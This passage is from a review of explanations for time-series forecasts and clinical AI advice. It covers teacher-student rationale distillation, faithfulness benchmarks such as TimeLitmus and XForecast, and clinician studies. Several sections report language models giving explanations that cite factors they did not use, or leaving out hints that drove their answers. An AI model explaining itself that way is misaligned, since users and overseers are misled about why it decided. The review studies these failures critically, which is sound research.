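Each value moves part of the way toward a mean r̄, at a speed set by κ, with random noise u_t added. Pixtral Large, a Mistral AI model that reads images as well as text, received each series as numbers and as a plot. It wrote one sentence on the trend, one on the strength of the noise, and one on whether the highest and lowest values came at the beginning, middle or end.

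The researchers checked these sentences with a short program that computes the same facts from the numbers. Pixtral's sentences matched the program's results for 93% of trends and 95% of noise levels, and contradicted them for 5% of the extremes. Where Pixtral was plainly wrong, the researchers substituted the program's sentence. They kept Pixtral's sentence where the trend was ambiguous, as in a series with large swings that one reader might call rising and another flat.

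Two small Qwen2.5 students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on 180 of the series and tested on the other 20. They received the series as numbers, without plots, rescaled to between 00 and 99 so that each digit was one token. The table gives their scores against the computed facts.

| Sentence | 0.5 billion, before | 0.5 billion, after | 1.5 billion, before | 1.5 billion, after |
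|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| Extremes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 |

The larger student's score for locating extremes doubled, from 0.475 to 0.95. There were 20 test series, so each counts for five percentage points. The scores apparently include half a point for a sentence that neither agrees with the facts nor contradicts them, since 0.475 would otherwise mean 9.5 correct answers out of 20. Before training, the students could not produce the three-sentence format, so the researchers asked them three separate questions instead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what kind of answer was expected.

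The task may also have a shortcut. Every series starts at 0 and drifts toward its mean. If the mean is well above 0, the series will usually rise and have its lowest value near the beginning, so a student could learn to infer one sentence of its explanation from another. Test series generated by the same rule can't expose this shortcut, but series with a different starting point could.

Boileau and colleagues present the result as a step toward interpretable models that could run on a wearable device. The students did learn to describe these series, which is useful for checking a claim such as "the pressure is falling" in a forecaster's rationale, but the program that supplied the reference sentences can check such claims too. The students' descriptions can be judged true or false of the series but not faithful or unfaithful, because there is no prediction whose causes they could report.

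### How developers filter a teacher's reasons

When a student makes forecasts, errors in the teacher's reasons can affect those forecasts as well as the student's text. Developers therefore discard some of the reasons, and their criteria for keeping the rest affect the value of the student's explanations.

*Augur* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects for agreement. Its teacher, GPT-5 with help from a smaller Gemini model, looks for causal links between the quantities in a dataset. A program finds the most strongly correlated pairs, such as wind speed and a turbine's output. For each pair, a language model is given the two series as text and classifies the link as one driving the other, something else driving both, or coincidence. The results form a graph of arrows. If the arrows form a loop, the model removes the least plausible one. It then writes a summary of the graph.

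Because the teacher gives different answers on different runs, Cui and colleagues sample several graphs and keep the one that shares most arrows with the rest. For a graph k with arrows E_k, the score is

F(k) = Σⱼ |E_k ∩ Eⱼ|.

A second score favors short summaries whose claims all appear in the graph. Only explanations that score above a threshold go into the training data.

Agreement is a sensible way to remove random errors, but the filter will keep a mistake that the teacher makes every time. The sum, as written, also includes each graph's overlap with itself. Suppose two samples contain only the arrow from wind speed to output, and a third adds an arrow from output to air temperature. The first two score 3 and the third scores 4, so the filter chooses the third, even though no other sample supports its extra arrow.

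The student, Qwen3-8B, writes a causal rationale and then its prediction. It predicted whether wind-power output over the next 24 hours would be above average with an F1 score of 0.849, compared with 0.823 for the best competing model. For severe air pollution, the scores were 0.928 and 0.891. The teacher's judgments about the direction of the arrows helped, since replacing them with a simple correlation rule lowered the wind-power score from 0.85 to 0.76.

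People rated the causal correctness of Augur's wind-power summaries at 4.9, compared with 4.2 for GPT-4o's, but Augur's graphs matched physics only partly. Cui and colleagues compared the graphs with links that follow from how wind turbines work. Only 41% of Augur's arrows were among those links, though this precision was well above the 9 to 16% of five standard statistical methods. Augur found only 31% of the links. Most of its arrows are therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed, but a false arrow can still be a faithful reason if the student relies on it.

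Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCast*, had a more practical test because they forecast sales for the online shops Taobao and Tmall. Their system begins with a forecast from Chronos-2. Qwen3-32B then reads about upcoming promotions, holidays and price changes and either leaves the forecast unchanged or fills in a form with the main event, the direction, shape and size of its effect, the height of the peak and a short narrative. The text therefore adds information that past sales may not contain.

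To train the student, they obtained 11,627 forms from a teacher model. A program removed forms whose fields contradicted each other, as a falling direction and a multiplier above 1 would, which left 7,312. After shortening the texts, removing duplicates and rebalancing the types of case, they had 4,590. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The first rewarded fields that matched targets derived from the sales series, and the second rewarded forms that reduced the error of the final forecast.

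| Training so far | Error during events | Forecasts that the text made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.52% | 23.59% |
| Teacher's forms | 19.48% | 16.20% |
| Rewards for accurate fields | 19.16% | 16.03% |
| Rewards for better forecasts | 18.96% | 15.08% |

The error is the total absolute error as a percentage of total sales. Most of the gain came from the teacher's filtered forms. Rewarding better forecasts could teach the model to write false statements that happen to help, but the accuracy of the fields hardly changed in the last round, partly because the reward also required the form to stay accurate.

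In quiet periods, using the forms every time raised the error from 7.91% to 9.59%, so the system learned to skip them there and return the Chronos-2 forecast unchanged. These unchanged forecasts have no written reason. When the system does use a form, the written reason covers only the correction. For example, if Chronos-2 forecasts 100 sales and the holiday form raises this to 120, the form explains only the extra 20.

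Yang and colleagues also tested whether the forms matter by inverting every field and the narrative, then forecasting again with the same sales history and trained system. The error rose in 13 of 15 seven-day windows, by 0.76 percentage points at the median and 25.33 at worst. This is good evidence that the form's content influences the forecast, but it doesn't show which field matters, because they changed all of them together. A stated multiplier of 1.5 also doesn't mean that the system multiplies by 1.5, because the form passes through a text encoder and a learned gate before it reaches the forecast. A retailer can check the actual multiplier by dividing the final forecast by the one without text.

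### Reasons written with hindsight

Following TFRBench, a benchmark for forecasting rationales, *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives its teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a time series, the values that came next, and events that a search agent found for both periods. The teacher then writes a plan for forecasting the values it has already seen, with separate sections on the trend, seasonal pattern and special events. The training algorithm has no step that discards poor plans, and the paper lists the teacher's factual accuracy as a limitation.

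The student is Gemma 3, with four billion parameters. Its input is the past series as text, some summary statistics and a draft plan that Gemini wrote without access to future values. It has to produce the plan that Gemini wrote with access to those values. The student never receives them, so the system doesn't use them when it forecasts new data, but its explanations are a problem.

The teacher's plan explains an outcome. The teacher had nothing to predict, so the plan can't be a faithful account of how it made a prediction. A student that imitated such plans perfectly would write a plan R for a past series X with probability

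P(R | X) = Σ_Y P(Y | X) P(R | X, Y),

where Y runs over the possible futures. In other words, it would pick a future at random according to how likely it is, and then explain that future as if it had already happened. Suppose rain follows 30% of days with a certain pattern of humidity and pressure. The teacher writes about an approaching front after the days when it rained and about stable air after the others. The ideal student, given a new day with that pattern, would argue for rain three times in ten and against it seven times, sounding equally sure each time. If it always chose its likeliest wording instead, it might never mention rain at all. In neither case would the reader learn that the chance was 30%.

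One published example forecasts Amazon's share price for a week in June 2019. The student's plan describes a calm week and rules out "Federal Reserve announcements" as a cause of movement. The reference plan lists a meeting of the Federal Reserve's policy committee as one of the main causes of that week's rally. A language-model judge gave the student two points out of five for events but four overall, with full marks for domain knowledge and for matching its numbers. The judge also praised phrases, including "liquidity vacuums", that don't appear in the printed plan. Gemini had reformatted the outputs before grading, so the judge may have read different text from what a user would see.

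The student's written plan doesn't influence the forecast either. While the student reads its prompt, the system averages its internal vectors into one vector, multiplies that by a trainable matrix and places the result in front of the series in Chronos-2. Chronos-2 then makes the forecast in one pass while the student writes its plan. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses,

L = L_reason + L_forecast,

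so both outputs depend on the same student and will often agree. But deleting a sentence from the finished plan would leave the forecast unchanged.

Gemini's draft, unlike the student's plan, can influence the forecast because it is in the prompt. In an example about New York taxis, the draft projects a steady rise of two trips an hour and treats every day alike. The student's plan describes a morning rush on weekdays that disappears at weekends. The plan describes taxi traffic much better, but the vector that reached Chronos-2 came from a prompt containing the draft. A developer could find out what the draft contributed by rewriting it and running the forecast again.

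STRIDE reduced Chronos-2's scaled forecasting error from 0.698 to 0.674 on the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark. Ahamed and colleagues attribute the gain to the reasoning and support this with several controls on five datasets. In one control, they gave each series the reasons for a different series, and in another, they replaced the reasons with a short description of the dataset that contained no plan.

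| Dataset | Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned without reasons | Reasons from other series | Description only | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, weekly | 1.012 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 1.270 | 0.315 |
| Cloud computing, every 5 minutes | 0.647 | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.506 | 0.429 |
| KDD Cup 2018, hourly | 1.047 | 1.045 | 0.832 | 1.093 | 0.721 |
| US births, monthly | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.834 | 0.525 | 0.627 |
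| Retail sales, daily | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Correct reasoning made a very large difference on the solar power dataset and a moderate one on KDD Cup 2018. On cloud computing, reasoning taken from other series worked nearly as well as the correct reasoning. On births, a description with no reasoning did best. The claim that correct reasoning drives the gains therefore holds on only some of these datasets.

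The paper also gives a proof that reasons make the future less uncertain. The proof assumes that the student's vector identifies which of several possible futures will occur. But the student's prompt contains only information from the past series and its metadata. The vector can therefore help only if Chronos-2 did not use something in that series, or if the language models add outside knowledge, such as the fact that taxi drivers change shifts at about four in the afternoon. Seeing the future during training gives the student no further information about a new case.

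### Whether it helps to deploy the student

Suppose a hospital predicts deaths with a large teacher model and shows doctors explanations from a small student model trained to write like it. As with any surrogate, the explanations come from the student rather than the model that made the prediction. The student has learned what the teacher tends to write about such patients, which may differ from what drove the teacher's prediction. It can also make errors that the teacher's own explanation would have avoided.

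Letting the student make the predictions too, as a hospital could with Frosst and Hinton's decision tree, removes the mismatch between the model that predicts and the model that explains. But unlike a path through a tree, the student's written explanation may still not describe how it calculated the prediction.

The three forecasters differ in whether their explanations can affect the forecast. STRIDE deploys its student, but the finished plan cannot affect the forecast. In ReasonCast the form can, and the inversion test confirms that it does. Augur writes its rationale before its prediction, so the rationale can affect the answer. A developer could test how much by reversing one arrow, such as the one between wind speed and output, and letting the student continue from the altered text.

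Measuring accuracy can't replace testing whether a student's answers change when the evidence does. A study from November 2026 found students that answered more accurately but followed the evidence less. If a rain forecaster changed in this way, its forecasts would be correct more often and it might refer to humidity as fluently as before, but swapping in another day's humidity would change its answer less often. Anyone who judged the student only by its accuracy would wrongly conclude that its reasoning had improved.

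The Lapras method replaces written reasoning with hidden vectors. Like STRIDE's averaged vector, these can be part of the calculation, but people can't read them. A developer could train another model to put them into words, but its sentences would need the same tests as any other student's. Deploying the student makes those tests easier because the developer has its weights and can change a vector or a reading and rerun the student.

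## Tests of whether written reasons match predictions, 2024–2026

A written reason for a forecast can describe the series incorrectly, be wrong about what will happen next, or have nothing to do with how the model reached the forecast. Researchers built tests for each of these failures between 2024 and 2026, but only tests for the third failure measure faithfulness.

### Checking statements against the series

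The easiest check is whether a statement about the data is true. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial series and paired each with a question, such as where a spike occurs or whether the volatility changes. A program with access to the answers produced three explanations per series: a correct one, one with inaccurate numbers, and one that sounded plausible but was false. Six language models then wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the program's three, and graded single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect. One person checked the models' own explanations.

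The table gives the percentage of correct results. Guessing would score about 33% in the last two columns.

| Model | Writing | Picking the best of three | Grading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38 | 84 | 72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 67 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31 | 41 | 35 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30 | 74 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 | 56 | 47 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. This holds for Qwen and DeepSeek, but guessing inflates the judging scores and hardly helps with writing. Claude 3 Haiku would score 41% on judging if it recognized the correct explanation in 12% of cases and guessed in the rest, and it wrote correct explanations 31% of the time. None of the six models tested was among the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may judge better. Developers should still test a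 model's judgment on explanations with known errors before relying on it.

Even a perfect judge could not measure faithfulness from only the series, the question and the explanation. It could confirm that humidity rose after noon, but not whether a rain-forecasting model relied on humidity.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's explanation can faithfully describe the reasoning behind a wrong prediction. This may have happened when ChatGPT misread a table of share prices in 2023.

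### Grading reasons by how the future turned out

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) grades whole reasoning traces, which are step-by-step accounts of a series' trend, seasonal pattern and outside events. Its ten datasets include solar power, taxi trips and share prices. Such data come with no correct reasoning to compare a model's against, so the researchers had five language-model agents produce reference traces.

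A search agent looks up events in both the past and the forecast period. A reasoning agent writes several candidate traces, and a forecasting agent turns each into numbers without access to the future values. A verifier scores how well the numbers fit the text, from 1 to 5. The program picks the best candidate by combining this score with the forecast's error against the actual values. If that candidate doesn't beat a simple seasonal forecast, the verifier writes feedback and the cycle repeats, up to three times. A summary agent shortens the final trace.

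When Ahamed and colleagues gave these traces to language models, average forecasting accuracy rose from about 40.2% to 56.6%. The traces therefore affect the models' forecasts, but this is weaker evidence that the reasons in them are correct, because the program used the true future to choose them. If one candidate trace gives reasons why Apple's shares will rise next week and another gives equally good reasons why they will fall, the program will tend to keep the one that turned out to be right. A model given that trace will then forecast the right direction. The traces therefore contain some of the same hindsight as the plans later used to train STRIDE.

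The benchmark also uses a language model to grade each model's reasoning. Models with higher grades had lower forecasting errors, so the grades may help a company choose a model. But a stronger model could write better reasons and make better forecasts even if its forecasts don't depend on those reasons. Ahamed and colleagues also found that models often wrote fluent but inconsistent reasoning, which made forecasts worse in unpredictable domains such as finance. They call this "narrative bias".

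### Predicting the forecast from the explanation

An earlier test came closer to measuring faithfulness by comparing explanations with the model's forecast instead of the real outcome. In *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a language model receives a series and another model's forecast and writes an explanation without specific numbers. GPT-4, standing in for a human reader, then receives the series and a short tip based on the explanation and tries to reproduce the forecast. The explanation scores higher the closer GPT-4 gets to that forecast.

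A second version checks whether the explanation applies beyond one series. GPT-4 writes a program that generates a new series to fit the explanation, and the reader has to predict the forecaster's output for it.

The table shows the reader's error on yearly tourism data in the first version, on a scale from 0 to 2. As a control, Aksu and colleagues also had the explainer describe a random forecast.

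| Forecaster | No explanation | Explanation of a random forecast | Explanation of the real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.455 | 0.341 | 0.291 |
| PatchTST | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.335 |
| Moirai | 0.666 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| ETS | 0.416 | 0.362 | 0.296 |
| ARIMA | 0.451 | 0.413 | 0.376 |

Explanations of the real forecast helped most, but explanations of a random forecast gave 45 to 91% of the same improvement. Across both versions and three datasets, the random-forecast explanations did better than no explanation in 28 of 30 comparisons. Aksu and colleagues think this is because they designed the explanations to help with forecasting. Only the difference between the last two columns can come from information about the real forecast.

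Even that difference may arise because the explanation reveals the forecast. In one example, ARIMA predicted a level line after a steep fall. The explanation mentioned a "rather flat trajectory", and the reader's error dropped from 1.04 to 0.04. The reader only had to follow that description, which doesn't explain why the forecast levelled off. Such a description is useful if the forecast is hard to interpret, but it could be accurate whatever caused the forecast.

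The score also depends on which model reads the explanations. Without explanations, Llama 3 reproduced forecasts better than GPT-4 did, but it improved little or not at all when given them, so Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4. They then asked people to draw forecasts for 20 series. Explanations that both versions of the score had classed as useful improved people's accuracy by 5%, and the others reduced it by 11%.

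### Changing the factor that the explanation mentions

A more direct test changes one factor in the input and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to language models that predict from a series and a written event together. Its benchmark has 3,000 finance records and 1,856 traffic records. In finance, a model receives a share's recent prices, returns and trading volume along with a news event, and predicts a strong rise, weak rise, weak fall or strong fall. In traffic, it receives an incident report and an hour of sensor readings from before the report, and predicts minimal, moderate or severe disruption.

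The main test uses 546 pairs of cases. The two cases differ only in the series in 436 pairs, and only in the event in the other 110. Under rules that Gong and colleagues based on finance and traffic research, the two cases in every pair should have different answers. For example, good earnings should cause a strong rise after a quiet period but a weak one after a long climb, because the price may already reflect the news. The models answer each case separately, without being told that it belongs to a pair.

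Gong and colleagues then calculate two rates. The citation rate is the share of pairs in which at least one of the model's two explanations mentions the factor that changed. The claim-supported dependence rate, or support rate, covers only those pairs and is the share in which both answers are correct:

support rate = (pairs that cite the factor and have both answers right) / (pairs that cite the factor).

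Suppose a model answers 100 pairs. It cites the changed factor in 92 of them and gets both answers right in 20 of those 92. Its citation rate is 92% and its support rate is 20/92, or about 22%.

The table gives both rates, in percent, for the pairs in which the series changed.

| Model | Traffic, cited | Traffic, supported | Finance, cited | Finance, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 94.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 16.4 |
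| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9 | 21.6 | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 99.3 | 11.1 | 54.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 98.5 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 9.2 | 38.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 11.0 | 39.3 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5 | 100.0 | 4.4 | 53.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 14.6 |

In traffic, eight of the ten models cited the changed factor in over 90% of pairs, but every model's support rate was below 22%. When the event changed instead, most models cited it almost every time, and support rates ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.4 in finance to 63.6% for Qwen3.5-4B in traffic.

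In one example of this failure, MiniMax-M3 was given a pair of cases in which the share price had fallen by about 10% over 30 days. An analyst then downgraded the share in one case and upgraded it in the other. MiniMax-M3 correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but it predicted a strong fall both times.

### Wrong answers with real reasons

The support rate requires both answers to be correct, so it can miss real uses of a factor. Suppose an accident blocks a lane on a road where traffic is moving at 64 miles per hour, and the correct answer is "severe". In the paired case, traffic is already crawling and can't slow much more, so the correct answer is "minimal". A model that answers "severe" and then "moderate", citing speed both times, has responded to the speed, but the pair counts as unsupported because the second answer is wrong. A pair would also count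 as unsupported if the model treated existing congestion as making an accident worse and accurately gave that as its reason.

GPT-5.4's published scores imply that it got exactly one answer right in about 69% of the traffic pairs. In those pairs, it may have given the same answer twice, or changed its answer by too much or too little. Counting how often the answer changed, and in which direction, would distinguish these possibilities.

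When a model cites the changed factor in every pair, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 did in traffic, its support rate equals its accuracy on pairs, so the content of its explanations has no effect on the result. Random guessing among the three traffic answers would get both right in 11% of pairs, and half of the models scored about that or lower.

The finance results are more informative because models cited the series less often. DeepSeek R1 cited the changed factor in 33 of 300 pairs and got both answers right in 10 of those 33 (30%), compared with 31 of the other 267 (12%). All ten models did better on the pairs where they cited the factor than on finance series pairs overall, so a citation was at least a weak sign that the model used the factor. A model that neither uses nor mentions the series may forecast poorly, but that doesn't make its explanation unfaithful.

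The 31 pairs also show another kind of failure. DeepSeek R1 gave different, correct answers when only the series changed, so the series probably influenced it, but neither explanation mentioned the changed factor. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls such explanations incomplete. The support rate measures only whether explanations are what the paper calls unsound, meaning that they cite a factor that had no influence.

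Two correct answers are good evidence that a model used the series, but not that it used the cited feature. The finance pairs replace the whole price and volume record, so a model might cite an earlier price rise while responding to trading volume. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can change their answers after trivial edits, such as removing a comma. A new series changes many digits. TimeLitmus includes pairs whose correct answer stays the same, which can help show how often models change their answers when they should not.

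### The correction for difficult cases

Two hard questions are less likely to be answered correctly together than one, so a low support rate may only mean that the cases are difficult. Gong and colleagues therefore compare the share of pairs with both answers right with the share they would expect if success on one case were independent of success on the other:

Δ = P(both right) − A₀A₁,

where A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracies on the first and second cases of the pairs. For Qwen-Plus on the finance series pairs, A₀A₁ is 20.7% and the observed share is 4.3%, so Δ is −16.4 percentage points.

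On these pairs, Δ was negative for all ten models, ranging from −6.3 to −16.4 points, and every confidence interval was below zero. On the traffic series pairs, nine of the ten intervals included zero. The low support on traffic series that Gong and colleagues emphasize is therefore about what you would expect from the models' accuracy on single cases.

This correction accounts for difficulty, but it can't show whether a model used the factor. The table shows four invented models. All figures are in percent except Δ, which is in percentage points.

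| What the model does | A₀ | A₁ | Both right | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the series correctly every time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ignores the series, and its answer always fits the first case | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the series, and its answer fits each case half the time | 50 | 50 | 0 | −25 |
| Changes its answer every time, but always gets one case wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 | −25 |

A Δ of zero can therefore mean that the model used the series perfectly or not at all, and a negative Δ is just as ambiguous. GPT-5.4's Δ on the traffic pairs was zero, but its scores imply an accuracy of about 75% on one side of the pairs and 12% on the other, so it may have given much the same answer whatever the series. The correction also covers all the pairs, including those in which the model never cited the factor.

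In another experiment, Gong and colleagues showed models two cases together and asked how the expected response should differ. For changes in the traffic series, the models were right 70 to 88% of the time, so they mostly knew the rule but failed to apply it to single cases. In finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were right only 30 to 35% of the time. These models don't seem to share the benchmark's assumptions about how earlier price movements affect the response to news. Many of their errors in finance may come from this disagreement rather than from unfaithful explanations.

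### People and fine-tuned models

Three people who had not helped build the benchmark each answered the same 200 questions, with the same information as the models. For each measure, the table compares their average percentage of correct results with the best model's. Hard pairs are similar real cases with different correct answers.

| Test | People, finance | Best model, finance | People, traffic | Best model, traffic |
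|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cases | 71.7 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Pairs with a changed series | 53.3 | 20.0 | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| Hard pairs | 36.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 15.0 |

The models' poor scores therefore can't be due only to missing information. But people also failed about half of the pairs with a changed series. Even if they had always explained their answers honestly and mentioned the series, their support rate would have been only about 50%, which is a more realistic standard for the models than 100%.

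Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on 3,000 ordinary cases, each with the correct answer, the relevant evidence and a short rationale. In finance, the smaller model's explanations then included 52.0% of the required evidence, up from 50.6%. But the share of series pairs for which it got both answers right fell from 9.3% to 6.7%, and the larger model's accuracy on single finance cases fell from 40.3% to 36.1%. Neither model improved consistently on the paired tests. Like the students trained on a teacher's reasons, these models could learn to cite better evidence without making better use of it in their answers.

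The models' final answers may not show the whole effect, however. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the input and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For the smaller model in finance, removing the event lowered the log-probability by 0.068 before fine-tuning and by 0.287 afterward. The event had gained influence, but not enough to make the answers on paired cases more consistent, so a support rate based only on final answers would miss the change.

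### Explanations that help on average

In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 language models answer two-choice questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. Most of the questions came from real records, and the records in each pair differed in at most two features.

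Mayne and colleagues measure the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader predicts 70% of the answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues' result is compatible with the low support rates in TimeLitmus, partly because they count a reader's prediction as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that an accident will be more disruptive when traffic is slow, and gives slow traffic as its reason. A reader can then correctly predict that the model will forecast less disruption on a clear road. The explanation scores well on Mayne and colleagues' measure, but the support rate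 counts the pair as a failure.

An average gain can also hide failures in particular cases. Suppose a reader predicts 100 answers, 10 of which depend on a factor the explanation doesn't mention. Explanations raise the reader's correct predictions from 66 to 77 on the other 90 answers but lower them from 4 to 2 on those 10, so the total still rises from 70 to 79. Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models acting as readers predicted the wrong answer. They caution that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

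Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions chosen because a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. The gain was −8.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and −19.0% for Gemma 4 12B, though only Gemma's was clearly below zero. These models usually left the hint out of their explanations. TimeLitmus also concentrates on difficult cases, since the correct answer changes in all 546 of its main pairs.

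Most of the average gain also doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the leading GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, a model's own explanation added 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than another model's. This difference is good evidence of some self-knowledge, but much of the benefit comes from a sensible account of the case that another model could have written. Explanations of a random forecast helped the reader in *XForecast* in much the same way.

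None of Mayne and colleagues' seven datasets contains time series, so their result may not carry over to forecasts. Their method could be applied to the pairs in TimeLitmus. A reader would see GPT-5.4's answer and explanation for the clear road and predict its answer for the congested one, then repeat the task with another model's explanation. This test would give GPT-5.4 credit for accurately explaining an answer based on a mistaken assumption about traffic, and would show whether its explanation was more informative than the other model's.

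## Explanations in high-stakes decisions, up to December 2026

An explanation's faithfulness to the model does not determine whether it improves a doctor's decisions. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare people deciding alone, people who see the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with an explanation. If doctors are right 60% of the time alone, 75% with the prediction and 75% with both, the explanation added nothing, but without the second group researchers would attribute part of the gain to it. Few studies of explained time series predictions include all three groups, and most of the models they test are not language models.

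### Heart and brain signals

A prediction can help doctors even without an explanation. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs) first without and then with a probability and a diagnosis from a model called MyoECG. Of 2,418 decisions, 317 changed from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong, a net gain of nine percentage points. An explanation would be most useful for the 100 decisions that cardiologists got wrong only after seeing the model's output.

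*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested prototypes on brain recordings from intensive care. The network sorts each recording into one of six types by comparing it with stored real recordings. Eight people, including a nurse and an EEG technician but no EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the help of a similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities. Average accuracy was 47% without this help and 71% with it, and all eight improved.

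The bar chart alone might have produced this large gain, since a participant could have chosen the tallest bar every time without looking at the prototype. Barnett and colleagues also picked recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the test contained few of the ambiguous cases in which a user might spot a wrong prediction from a poor match.

The evidence on whether highlighting segments of an ECG helps clinicians is mostly opinion. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that clinicians find heat maps "somewhat helpful" for their confidence but seldom change a patient's management because of them. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians. Studies of example-based explanations have also relied on interviews,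 with three intensive care clinicians in *INSIGHTS* (2026) and with ECG specialists in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025). Interviews are useful for learning what clinicians want, but they don't measure how explanations affect decisions.

### Intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) is the cleanest test of an explanation's own effect. The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with doses from an AI system that was not a language model, and some with the AI's doses plus the features that most influenced them.

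The AI's advice changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. For the other drug, the change was the same either way. The explanation had no visible effect on how much doctors relied on the advice. The experiment could not measure accuracy, because nobody knows the correct doses for such patients. It showed that questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour, since doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

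In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors notice dangerous advice. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. A screen displayed each recommendation with four explanations: the most important features, the most influential training cases, the predicted change in mortality, and a comparison with other doses.

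The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The explanations may not have contributed to this difference, since every recommendation included them and the unsafe doses were so extreme that a doctor could reject them without knowing the AI's reasons.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people. The training cases are the closest of the four explanations to prototypes. The physicians rated them least useful by far, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked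 at them more than any other explanation relative to their size on the screen.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients under three conditions: without help, with the model's dose, and with the dose and an explanation. Accuracy improved slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a useful effect.

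The largest of these experiments, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that doctors can improve on bad advice even when it comes as a simple recommendation. In it, 228 physicians worked through six difficult cases in which the AI was often wrong. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a weak recommendation made physicians reconsider their own assessment. In another sepsis study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, information about what other doctors had done led many clinicians to second-guess their first choice.

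### Reasons supplied by a language model

The best evidence on how doctors respond to a language model's reasons comes from questions about skin disease, not time series. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which answers medical questions and cites its sources. They had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and how much they relied on CORA differed sharply depending on that judgment.
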